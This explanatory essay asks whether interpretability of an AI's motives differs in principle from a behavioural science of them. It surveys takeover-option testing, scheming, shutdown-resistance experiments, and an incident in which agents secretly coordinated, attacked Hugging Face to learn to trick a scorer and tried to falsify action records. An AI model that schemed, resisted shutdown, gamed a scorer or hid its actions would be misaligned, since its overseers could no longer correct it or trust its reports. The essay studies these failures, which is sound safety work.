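# Does mechanistic understanding of an AI's motives differ in principle from a behavioural science of them?

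## The question and the background it needs

In AI safety research, an AI's motives are whatever in it determines which of its available options it prefers. People disagree about whether that is an inner state, something like a stored goal, or just a stable pattern in what the system does. Either way, researchers can observe how the system acts under many kinds of training and in many circumstances, and build a theory that predicts its behaviour in new ones, which is roughly how people come to know one another. Or they can examine its internal computations to work out what it is after. The question is whether a completely successful behavioural theory would still leave out something that only looking inside can provide.

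The question grew out of a practical difficulty. An AI has a takeover option when it has a real chance of seizing power that humans could not take back. If safety depends on the AI declining that option, its developers will want to check beforehand that it would. But the only direct check is to give the AI the option, and if the AI takes it, nobody can correct the mistake and test again.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in his 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained and tested on. An input here is the AI's whole situation, including its history and the means available to it, not only the text it is given. An input is safe if people can test the AI on it without risking catastrophe, whatever the AI does.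 Carlsmith calls an input dangerous when successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option for the AI.

The leap from safe inputs to dangerous ones need not be hard in itself. Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. The AI also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on all conceivable ones. Still, AIs are harder to judge than Bob. The more capable an AI becomes, the fewer situations are safe to test it in. A system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security, and one that manipulates people well enough is dangerous to talk to. If an AI behaves well when it has one option to take over, that is evidence about how it will behave when it has the next, but there too it must behave well the first time. An AI with bad motives may also pass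 up a poor chance because it expects a better one, so a refusal can mislead.

Testers could stage a fake takeover option and see what the AI does. Carlsmith agrees that this would help enormously if it worked in full generality, but he does not count on it, because an AI smarter than its testers may be able to recognize the fake and wait for a real option. So someone has to predict the AI's choice from other evidence.

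### What there is to look at inside

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a toy example shows their basic parts. This network takes a single number *x*, computes *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), and outputs *y* = 3*h*. The numbers 2, −1 and 3 are its weights (engineers call the −1 a bias, but count it among the weights), and they stay the same whatever the input. The intermediate value *h* is an activation, which depends on the input. When *x* is 2, *h* is 3 and the output is 9. Anyone who knows the three weights can work out the output for every value of *x*, including values nobody has tried. The output is zero for *x* up to one half, then rises by six for each unit increase in *x*.

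A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, does arithmetic of the same general sort with billions of weights. It takes in text, computes activations layer after layer, and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training, not an engineer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little so that the outputs score better on a measure the developer has chosen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that people specify how models learn "but not what they learn".

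This is why a developer can have every weight and still not understand the network. Programmers who write software themselves know what each line is for, but training a network gives its developer a file of exact numbers with no account of what any of them is for. According to Carlsmith, people can predict rather little about a trained model's behaviour by examining its weights directly, and they mostly cannot describe the algorithm it runs at any level above a full listing of the network. The toy network has a higher-level description, "zero up to one half, then a steady climb", but nobody has the equivalent for a language model.

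Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Barez and colleagues point out that it has one large advantage over brain science, which is that anyone with the network's file can observe and alter its internal states.

Not everyone has the file. In their proposals for outside testing of AI models, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish levels of access:

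- With **black-box access**, a tester can give the model inputs and see its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before answering, but cannot examine weights or activations.
- With **white-box access**, the tester can also inspect the activations, compute gradients (how much a small change in each weight would change the result) and train the model further.
- Grey-box access lies between, for instance when a company releases the probabilities behind each output but not the weights.

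*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, documentation, data and internal test results that surround a model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), most third-party evaluations at the time were done with black-box access, the most limited kind.

The behavioural and internal routes to an AI's motives correspond only partly to black-box and white-box access, because a person can have white-box access without learning anything from it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) mostly keeps to black-box methods even though some models have public weights, partly because the internal information in such a complicated network is hard to use. A developer with all of a model's weights can still study it purely by what it does, by running it on a million prompts, retraining it on different data and running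 it again. The retraining changes the weights, but the developer need not know what any weight does. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if the researcher studies particular internal parts and intervenes on them to show that they cause the behaviour.

### Carlsmith's question

Carlsmith raised the question in October 2024, in an essay on what he called motivation control: ways of making sure that an AI's motives would lead it to reject a takeover option. He used the phrase "read access" for direct knowledge of an AI's motives, gained by inspecting its internals, so that nobody has to infer the motives from behaviour. Read access would not remove the need to predict. Someone who knew an AI's motives would still have to work out what those motives lead to when a takeover option appears. But Carlsmith thought that person would be in a much better position than one who had only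 the results of tests. (He paired it with "write access", the power to set the motives directly, and assumed that nobody could write what they could not also read.)

For the case where the internals stay opaque, he described a "behavioral science of AI motivation", which studies how AIs act under varied training and circumstances in order to predict their conduct in untested situations. He admitted that this was a catch-all category, covering whatever science people can do without transparency until they know what they are doing. It differs only by degree from training the AI on good behaviour and hoping for the best. He thought that, at best, researchers might learn so much about how AIs respond to different kinds of feedback that they would justifiably stop worrying about an AI having the option to take over, even though they had never been able to test that case. He noted that much of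 human trust in other creatures has developed this way.

An ideal behavioural science would correctly predict what an AI will do on inputs no one has tried, including options to take over. If its practitioners described the AI's motives and their descriptions kept proving correct, they would arguably have access to those motives. In a long footnote on read access, Carlsmith asked whether there is a principled distinction between this kind of success and what ambitious mechanistic interpretability seeks. Interpretability is called "ambitious" when it seeks a complete causal account of the model's computation, whereas some researchers are content with tools that detect or adjust one behaviour at a time. Carlsmith answered "Intuitively, yes", but admitted that he did not have an articulation of the difference.

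In the main text, he expected the distinction between read access and other kinds of understanding to get tricky, and he allowed that it might not be worth saving in the end. He guessed that it was worth keeping for now.

By the following August, Carlsmith had revised this distinction. *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the available tools into "behavioral science", which deals with an AI's external behaviour and leaves its internals opaque, and "transparency tools", which reduce that opacity. The second category is broader than read access and includes insight into an AI's reasoning and its picture of the world as well as its motives. Interpretability is one way to gain this insight. Another is to build an AI from parts that plan in readable English, as a corporation plans in memos.

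He also grants that the lines between the categories "can get somewhat blurry". Standard training already changes a model's internal variables, and developers have "perfect access to the weights", but neither fact makes a model transparent in the sense he cares about. A behavioural scientist who tests how an AI's conduct changes after interventions on its internals has also begun, he says, to border on transparency tools. This doesn't worry him much in the 2025 essay, because his purpose there is to make AIs safe, and he expects the most promising approaches to combine behavioural science with transparency tools. Anyone who wants to know whether behavioural evidence could ever be enough by itself still needs a clear line between them, and for that person the question of 2024 is still open.

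### What "differ in principle" could mean

The question is hard partly because "differ" can mean several things. The two kinds of knowledge might differ in the evidence they rest on, the facts they provide, how much work a prediction takes, or how much confidence the prediction deserves when the AI may be trying to deceive. An argument can settle one of these without settling the others, and Carlsmith answered yes without spelling out the difference, so he could have meant any of them. "In principle" also requires that the difference would remain if researchers had far better tools and far more time than they have now.

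Behavioural and mechanistic study draw on different data by definition, but it is less clear that the data stay separate in use. Barez and colleagues write a model as a function *f* from possible inputs *X* to outputs *Y*. Behavioural study works from pairs of an input *x* and its output *f*(*x*), for inputs in some finite test set *D* within *X*. A takeover option is a member of *X* that nobody can safely put into *D*. Mechanistic study examines the activations and weights that produce the output. But to find out that a pattern of activations is related to deception, a researcher normally has to compare it with cases where the model did deceive someone, and Barez and colleagues themselves say that behavioural evaluations help to validate mechanistic findings. If researchers always need behaviour to interpret internal evidence, the contrast is between behavioural evidence alone and behavioural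 evidence combined with internal evidence.

The two approaches would differ more deeply if they yielded different facts. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one relying on something robust and the other on a brittle shortcut. The importance of this depends on which inputs the models match on. If two AIs match on every input in *D* but differ outside it, the difference inside them may be what a forecaster needs to know. If they match on every input in *X*, including takeover options, looking inside still reveals a further fact, but that fact makes no difference to what either AI will ever do. Whether it could still be a fact about motives depends on what a motive is.

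Behavioural tests at present take fewer resources than mechanistic work. They need only runs of the model and a comparison of its outputs with the right answers, while mechanistic work, according to Barez and colleagues, takes computing power, researchers' time and slow, complicated experiments. Differences like these shrink as tools improve, so they are poor candidates for a difference in principle. But some tasks will always take too many resources. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10^470 possible texts only a hundred fragments long, so no one will ever learn a model's behaviour by trying everything. If knowing the mechanism let us predict behaviour without trying every text, as it does for the toy network with three weights, and no behavioural theory could do the same, the difference would be one of resources and still deserve to be called a difference in principle.

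Unlike the subjects of most sciences, an AI might try to deceive the people studying it. The worst case is scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training and testing in order to gain power later. Carlsmith thinks that behavioural science alone would struggle to identify an AI that was good enough at this. Barez and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model which passes a safety test may simply have learned to recognise tests. The same behavioural evidence, fitting the same theory equally well, would justify more trust in an honest AI than in one that knew what its examiners were looking for. Evidence from an AI's internals would have an advantage over behavioural evidence only if the AI found it harder to manipulate. Whether it does depends on what AIs can control in themselves, which could change from one generation of models to the next.

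## How behaviour is used to predict what an AI would do with a takeover option

Researchers predict what an AI would do with a takeover option from its behaviour in tests where nothing irreversible can happen. They vary the AI's circumstances and training, infer what goals it seems to have, and check that theory on situations they had held back. The hardest step is then extrapolating to a takeover option, a situation that nobody has tried. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately on language models.

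### Mapping what the AI does

Carlsmith uses the term "accessible behavioral profile" for everything an AI does on inputs that are both safe and available for testing. Many safe inputs are not available. For example, testers might want to know how an AI would behave if someone had really cured cancer, but they have no way to arrange that, even if the test would be safe. If a task takes months or needs very expensive equipment, they may be able to test it only a few times.

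Even the available inputs are far too many to try, so testers build a profile from a large sample and look more closely wherever something worrying turns up. If an AI blackmails someone in a simulated office, they can run hundreds of versions of the office to find out which details lead to the blackmail. Testers also have to judge the behaviour they see. Carlsmith worries that they may soon be unable to, as AIs take long series of complicated actions in fields their testers don't understand.

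A record of results alone would leave out too much, because different behaviour can produce the same result. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two people who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Their AI example is two coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions on a computer) whose bug fixes pass every test. One agent wrote in special answers for the failing cases, while the other repaired the underlying fault. An observer could tell the agents apart by the size and structure of their edits.

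Cherep and colleagues formalise the general point using π for an AI's policy (its way of choosing actions), *M*(π) for its score on some task, and φ(π) for the property researchers care about, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two policies can have the same *M* but different φ. A behavioural test adds a measurement of the AI's actions, *B*(π), which must differ whenever φ differs. This requirement is hard to meet when φ is whether the AI would refuse a takeover option, because no safe test can include such an option.

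### Varying the circumstances

Suppose an AI in a test interferes with an attempt to shut it down. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) notes at least two possible explanations. The AI may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers, who designed the scenario to produce shutdown resistance, may have found an input that makes the model behave oddly. In the second case, they could have got it to do almost anything with the same effort. Running the scenario with and without a threat to the AI helps to separate these explanations. If the AI interferes with people's plans just as often when nothing threatens it, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

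Their other example, which is closer to the takeover problem, is a newly trained model that interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessors did. The model may have a weaker drive to survive, or it may have become more reluctant to interfere with any process humans have set up. Both explanations fit the shutdown tests, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that looks nothing like a shutdown. To find out which is right, testers can compare cases where interfering would save the AI with cases where it would make no difference. An AI that is trying to survive should interfere more when doing so would save it.

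Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied this approach to 23 language models in 11 simulated environments. In one environment, an AI sorts messages for a chief executive and has the chance to bury one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, a user asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the researchers check whether it does. They varied 12 features of these environments. They called six features strategic because these affect what an AI pursuing a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving. The strategic features include whether the AI's goal conflicts with what the humans want, whether they are about to replace it, whether anyone will review its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The six non-strategic features include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and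 instructions to act independently or to consult humans.

The researchers set each feature at random, independently of the others, and collected more than 600,000 samples. They then fitted an equation for the odds that a model misbehaves:

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Here *b* is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and each *c* is the effect of one feature's setting. Working with odds puts rare and common behaviour on the same scale. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, and a 33% rate to 50%.

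Strategic and non-strategic features had about equal power to explain misbehaviour. Some of the largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, putting that goal in conflict with the humans', telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The researchers found no trend for strategic features to matter more in more capable models, although there was some evidence that those models respond more strongly to conflicts between goals. They regard the division into strategic and non-strategic features as a judgement call. Still, strategic calculation explained at most part of the misbehaviour in these tests, which counts against predicting a takeover decision purely from what a calculating agent would gain by it.

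As in most research of this sort, the models in the study typically didn't misbehave in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers had to change the environments until the models did. Doing that carelessly can create a false result. Suppose testers adjust a scenario in which an AI faces replacement until the AI misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Part of the drop would have happened anyway, because they had stopped at a version where the rate happened to be high, and almost any change would have lowered it. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by trying out their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. Even so, they avoid calling the behaviour "misaligned", because that would suggest that it came from the model's values, and their observations often allow other explanations.

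### Varying the training

Developers can also change the AI itself. They can record its profile at intervals during training, or train several copies in different ways and compare them. Nobody can raise the same child twice, so the study of people has no real counterpart to this evidence.

The behavioral selection model, a theory from December 2025, is meant to predict which motives a given kind of training will produce. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which an AI acts, a program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever computations led to high scores. In this theory, a motive is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result. A motive gains influence if those actions score well. To judge how likely training is to produce a motive, researchers ask what an AI with that motive would do during training and how it would score. They use the concept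 to predict outputs from inputs, so they need not suppose that the network contains anything shaped like a motive.

Consider a coding AI whose score is the number of test cases its program passes plus a rating from another AI model. Suppose that one of the test cases contains a mistake, so that only faulty code passes it. An AI that wants what its developers want will write correct code, fail that test, and lose marks. But at least three other sorts of AI would get full marks:

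- An AI that wants a high score for its own sake writes whatever the scoring program rewards.
- An AI that wants something distant, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run, also writes what the program rewards, because it expects that scoring well is how it will get into real use with its goal intact. This is a schemer.
- An AI with no overall aim may have a bundle of separate habits, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing a rater when there is a rater, which together produce the same code.

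As long as the three AIs write the same code, they get the same scores, so training doesn't favour one over another. They may act very differently once deployed. The AI that wants a high score will probably keep doing whatever is rewarded locally. The paperclip AI will try to gain lasting power. The third AI's behaviour would depend on which habits are in its bundle.

Researchers can try to break the tie with considerations other than the score. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than a long list of habits, which counts against the bundle of habits. Almost all of the many possible distant goals would lead an AI to scheme, which makes scheming more likely. But a schemer has to work out each time why it should score well, while habits are quick to apply, and this counts against scheming. Nobody has a rule for weighing these considerations.

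In another test, the developers make the AI a believable offer of a high score for doing something harmful. The AI that wants high scores accepts, but the schemer refuses because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. An AI with the intended motives would refuse too, so the test can rule out the score-seeker but can't distinguish between the other two.

Training also doesn't always produce the motive that would score best. An AI may never find a way of cheating that would have raised its score, and so never learn it. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear which flaws in training lead to which kinds of bad behaviour later. An AI that has earned rewards by cheating may go on to cheat elsewhere, but it doesn't follow that it would try to take over.

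### Testing a theory of motives

If several motives fit the behaviour so far, the natural next step is to turn each into a theory precise enough to be proved wrong, and test it on situations that weren't used to build it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested a very simple theory in this way on one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They theorised that when the model can protect a goal only by doing some harm, it weighs how important the goal is against how severe the harm is.

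They first measured importance and severity separately. They showed the model goals in pairs and asked which would be worse to lose, and showed it harms in pairs and asked which would be more severe. From the probabilities behind its answers they gave each goal *i* a number *u*ᵢ, chosen so that

P(losing *i* is worse than losing *j*) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ))

The probability that the model prefers goal *i* is one half if the two goals have equal numbers, and it approaches 1 as *i*'s number rises above the other's. The same method assigned numbers to harms. The model's answers were consistent enough that a single ranking matched its preference in 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms.

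Jaipersaud and Creager then combined goals and harms. According to the theory, how strongly the model leans towards doing the harm is a constant, plus a multiple of the goal's importance, plus a (presumably negative) multiple of the harm's severity. They fitted these multiples on some of the conflicts and used them to predict others, including conflicts with goals or harms left out of the fit. The theory explained more than half of the variation in the conflicts they had held back. This is a success for behavioural science, because the rankings came from questions that never set a goal against a harm, yet they predicted how the model would choose when the two conflicted. But the theory leaves far too much unexplained for a forecast that has to be right the first time.

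The prediction also has to hold when the model acts instead of just answering a question. In one setup, the model's one-word choice predicted almost perfectly which action it then took. But its behaviour also depended a good deal on how the conflict was presented. Putting the conflict in a fictional story made the model more inclined to refuse, but largely preserved the ranking of conflicts by risk. The rate of harmful actions rose when the model responded by operating a software tool, and fell when it discovered the conflict by looking through a mailbox.

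To see why the rate fell, Jaipersaud and Creager split it in two:

rate of harmful actions = (how often the model reaches a decision) × (how often that decision is harmful)

Suppose that a model does harm in 5% of test runs. It might reach a decision in every run and choose harm in 5% of them, or it might reach a decision in only 10% of runs and choose harm in half of those. The second case gives much more reason to worry about a more capable successor, which might reach a decision more often. In the simulated workplaces that Jaipersaud and Creager used, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, and much less from refusals. A model's low rate of harm can therefore be partly due to its limited competence.

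### Extrapolating to the option nobody can test

Carlsmith illustrates the last step with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. In his example, an AI never meets one of these fans in training or testing, but it always has access to a button that would give it more computing power and so help it with many kinds of tasks. Its developers train it to do its work without pressing the button. Will it press the button the first time it talks to a Dolphins fan?

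The button, which gives the AI extra computing power, is meant to make bad behaviour tempting. It would be easy to predict that an AI won't adopt a new religion when it meets a fan of a particular football team, because hardly any motive would lead it to do that. Extra computing power, like power in general, is useful for almost any goal, so many different motives could lead an AI to press the button.

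Carlsmith thinks the developers could be confident about what the AI will do when it first talks to a Dolphins fan. They could also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test the AI with each group before it meets a Dolphins fan. If it leaves the button alone in all three cases, they have strong evidence that it will do the same with Dolphins fans. He assumes here that the AI is not trying to mislead them. If it isn't, there is no particular reason why a policy that held up with Jets fans would fail with Dolphins fans.

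The inference works because the developers know that Dolphins fans were missing from training by accident, for reasons unrelated to how tempting the button is. A takeover option is missing because of the power it would give the AI, and that same power might change the AI's choice. Developers can hold out other groups of fans, types of office or months of the calendar, and each success supports the claim that such differences don't matter, but none of these experiments tests whether real, irreversible power matters.

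Testers can get closer to the takeover case by offering an AI somewhat more power than it has had before, new options, or new occasions to reflect on its values, and checking whether it still behaves well. Carlsmith recommends this, but thinks it plausible that these safe tests will miss some of what matters about a real takeover option. The theory that Jaipersaud and Creager tested has a similar limit. Their scales ran from short delays and routine disruptions up to life-threatening injuries and a hundred deaths. Someone could extend the line to the overthrow of human government, but the data don't show whether it stays straight that far out.

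An AI's behaviour with safe options is an even weaker guide to what it would do with a takeover option if its abilities increase at the same time. Carlsmith imagines giving a kind and apparently honest person a chance to kill you and take your money. Most people would be less sure that the person would refuse if the person had first taken a drug that greatly increased their intelligence. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to raise an AI's abilities only while its options are still safe, and to test it again thoroughly before giving it any dangerous ones. He isn't sure there is any principled way to learn beforehand everything that could go wrong, and suspects that some "stepping into the unknown" will always remain.

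### Working back from an incident

Investigators sometimes have to work out an AI's motive after it has acted. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers.

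The most direct evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack. Their actions also fit this. The attack grew out of earlier joint projects to fool the scorer, and many agents were already convinced that nobody could solve their tasks legitimately. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection.

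The investigators needed to know what the agents believed to reach this finding. The agents already had a way to generate the answers to their tasks and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, could have submitted them for full marks. They held back because they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. Someone who saw only the agents' actions, and assumed the agents knew how the scoring worked, might have concluded that they didn't much want to pass. An action shows what an agent wants only if one also knows what the agent expects the action to achieve, and here the investigators could read that in the transcripts.

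Whether reading those transcripts counts as behavioural science is debatable. The model produces the text, but the text also records how the model reached its decision, and Carlsmith classifies it under transparency. He also warns that such reasoning often doesn't faithfully describe what drives the model. There is some reason to trust it in this case, because many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but seemed to have no interest in disguising their reasoning, which appeared in the same transcripts.

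A wish to beat the scorer doesn't explain everything either. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination among the agents to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might account for it. Retraining a copy without that part and repeating the test could check this, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, so they couldn't change one circumstance and see what happened. Because there was so much material, they also left most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a worrying bias in a study of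 motives. The investigation gives a well-supported account of one episode, but it also didn't cover what these agents would do with a more dangerous option.

### The case for relying on behaviour

Despite these difficulties, people rely on behavioural evidence whenever they trust each other. Carlsmith observes that nobody has a very useful brain-based lie detector or a written record of another person's thoughts, and that knowledge of the brain's mechanisms does little to help predict what someone will want or do. Introspection helps, but much of what we know about human psychology comes from watching people. The terms people use to predict each other, such as integrity or narcissism, probably came from rather unsystematic observation of this kind.

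The same effort could be far more systematic with AIs. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law limit them. Researchers can quickly run an AI through a huge number of situations, repeat any of them with one detail changed, or retrain the AI and start over, and they can hand much of this work to other AIs. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will soon go through much more extensive behavioural testing than any human does, even humans in positions where trust matters most. He also notes that if AIs turn out to matter morally, that should restrict what researchers do to them.

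He therefore separates two standards. The first is to trust an AI with a takeover option at least as much as we would trust a human with it, which he thinks may not be very hard to reach for AIs of roughly human ability. The second is to be justifiably confident that the AI will refuse the option. He says the second standard is the one that matters in the end, and that an AI that matches a human might fall well short of it, since few people would be comfortable giving any human the power to take over the world.

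In a later essay on whether AIs' motives may be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith argues that safety depends on an AI's overall pattern of behaviour, and whether it goes catastrophically wrong in practice. He writes that finding that an AI's decisions come from a tangle of circuits unlike ours isn't enough to show that it is unsafe. Image-recognition programs make some mistakes that no human would make, and people still use them successfully on pictures unlike those in their training. But he grants that strange motives make it harder for humans to predict how an AI will act in a new case. This weakens the comparison with trust between people, because we predict a friend's behaviour using concepts tested on humans for thousands of years, and those concepts may fit an AI badly in just the cases where we have no data.

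Cherep and colleagues defend behavioural tests for a different reason. They agree that studying a system's mechanisms can support strong claims about causes inside it, but they think it is hard to turn those claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold across many environments. They propose using behavioural tests to find a pattern and interpretability research to explain how the system produces it. If they are right, a forecaster who understood every circuit in an AI would still need to work out how it would act in a new environment.

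### Knowing how a mind was made

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Carlsmith's two categories, behavioural science and transparency, make it sound as if a mysterious AI had fallen out of the sky. People design and train AIs, and knowing how they did so is informative. Byrnes returned to Carlsmith's example of his friend Bob. Knowing that Bob is human helps you predict what he will do, even if you have no data on his behaviour and can't read his mind.

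Carlsmith replied that he meant the categories to cover this. He counts existing knowledge of how humans behave as behavioural science, where his essay had already put the study of training. He groups methods of building an AI that depend on understanding or designing its internals with the transparency tools.

The reply works well for Bob, because we have seen how a great many other humans behave and can infer things about him from that. It works less well for the behavioral selection model, in which a researcher works out which motives a scoring rule would favour before the AI exists. That reasoning infers motives from their causes, whereas behavioural tests infer them from the behaviour they produce. Carlsmith can still call it behavioural science, since people would have to check its predictions against the behaviour of trained AIs, but then the category includes nearly everything one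 could know about an AI without understanding its internals.

In Byrnes's example, the inference from the fact that Bob is human can draw on history, which records what many people did when they had the chance to seize power. Expecting a new AI to behave well because it was trained the same way as earlier, well-behaved ones is the same sort of inference. But unless some of those earlier AIs had a real takeover option and turned it down, their record covers only situations that were safe enough to give them.

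## How motives are read from a model's internals

No record of safe behaviour includes an AI's response to a chance to take over, but the weights that would produce that response already exist, and the AI's developers can inspect them. If they understood those weights well enough, they could work out the response without offering the AI the option. Nobody can do this with a large language model. Researchers have come close with some very small networks, but for large ones they have only partial tools, nearly all of which rely on behaviour at some stage.

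### A network that researchers almost fully understand

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113. The count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. They then examined its weights and activations to find out how it worked out the answers.

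The network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number *n* as an angle, *kn*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is a fixed whole number called a frequency. It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add two numbers, it combines the sines and cosines of their angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

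It then compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every possible answer *c*. The score for *c* is approximately

score(*c*) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here the sum runs over the five frequencies, and αₖ is the weight of each. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the *c* that equals *a* + *b* modulo 113 gets the highest score.

At frequency 14, with angles measured in 113ths of a turn, 100 is at 14 × 100 = 1,400, or 44 after subtracting whole turns. Likewise, 50 is at 22, so the sum 100 + 50 is at 66. The right answer, 37, is also at 66, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. But 45 is at 65, which gives a cosine of 0.998, so the other frequencies are needed to tell 37 and 45 apart. At frequency 35, 45 is nearly half a turn away from the sum, and the cosine is −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the cosines add up to 5 for 37 and about 1.4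 for 45.

If this account is right, the network should work about as well when the formulas replace its parts. Nanda and colleagues fitted trigonometric expressions to 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer and used them in place of the neurons' activations. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not fall. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything except those five cut the error by 70%.

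These checks are tests of behaviour, since each compares an edited network's outputs with the right answers. The researchers knew the right answer for every possible input, but someone with a theory of an AI's motives has no such list of right answers for situations where it could take over.

In the same study, a network's internals changed well before its behaviour did. At first the network memorised its training pairs and failed on the others. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data, its results on both sets of pairs hardly changed while the rotation method developed inside it. Its performance on new pairs jumped only later. Someone who knew what to measure could have seen the ability forming before ordinary tests revealed it. However, Nanda and colleagues learned what to measure by studying the finished network, and even then they had no general way to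 predict when the jump would come.

This took a lot of manual work on one simple task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by other researchers who got different circuits for the same task by changing the training settings. Understanding how one network adds therefore doesn't guarantee understanding how another does.

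### Finding concepts in activations

With larger networks, researchers usually start by looking for single concepts. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. If *g* is the list of activations, the probe computes a score for each possible class *k*:

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

That is, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers find the weights *w*ₖ by training the probe on examples whose class they know. A probe can also estimate a quantity. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) takes characters with known scores on five personality traits, records a model's activations for them, and fits an equation of the form

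trait score = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the average activation for all the characters with a given score.

Researchers first have to choose the concept and label the examples, and for a concept like deception the labels usually come from behaviour. A probe can also succeed by detecting information that the model never uses. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers found many kinds of linguistic information in networks' activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

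A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose concepts in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Its training penalises large totals of the strengths *f* as well as errors in the sum, so most of the strengths are zero for any given input. The directions are called features because many of them seem to stand for a single concept. The output is a short list of the features active at that point in the text.

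The features come without names, though. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a person or another model typically names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most and noting what they have in common. A name like "seeking power" is therefore a guess based on a sample of texts. The feature might activate whenever power is the topic, whatever the model prefers. Barez and colleagues also list technical faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that differ when training starts from a different random point.

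### Testing what a concept does

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can change it and watch what happens. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction *v* to the model's activations while it works:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added, and a negative α subtracts it. α needs tuning, because too large a value makes the model produce nonsense. If adding a "French" direction makes a model answer in French, that direction can affect its language. The evidence that steering worked is again a change in the model's behaviour.

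Circuit tracing is more ambitious. It starts from one particular output and works backwards to the features that produced it. A common way to estimate a feature's effect is to multiply its strength by the rate at which the output's score would change with it:

effect of feature *i* ≈ *f*ᵢ × (change in score per unit of *f*ᵢ)

A feature with strength 3 that raises the score by 0.2 per unit contributes about 0.6. Repeating this calculation between earlier and later features produces a graph of influences. The estimate can be wrong when effects aren't linear, and the graph covers only one response to one prompt. If the dictionary of features has wrong names or gaps, the graph will have them too.

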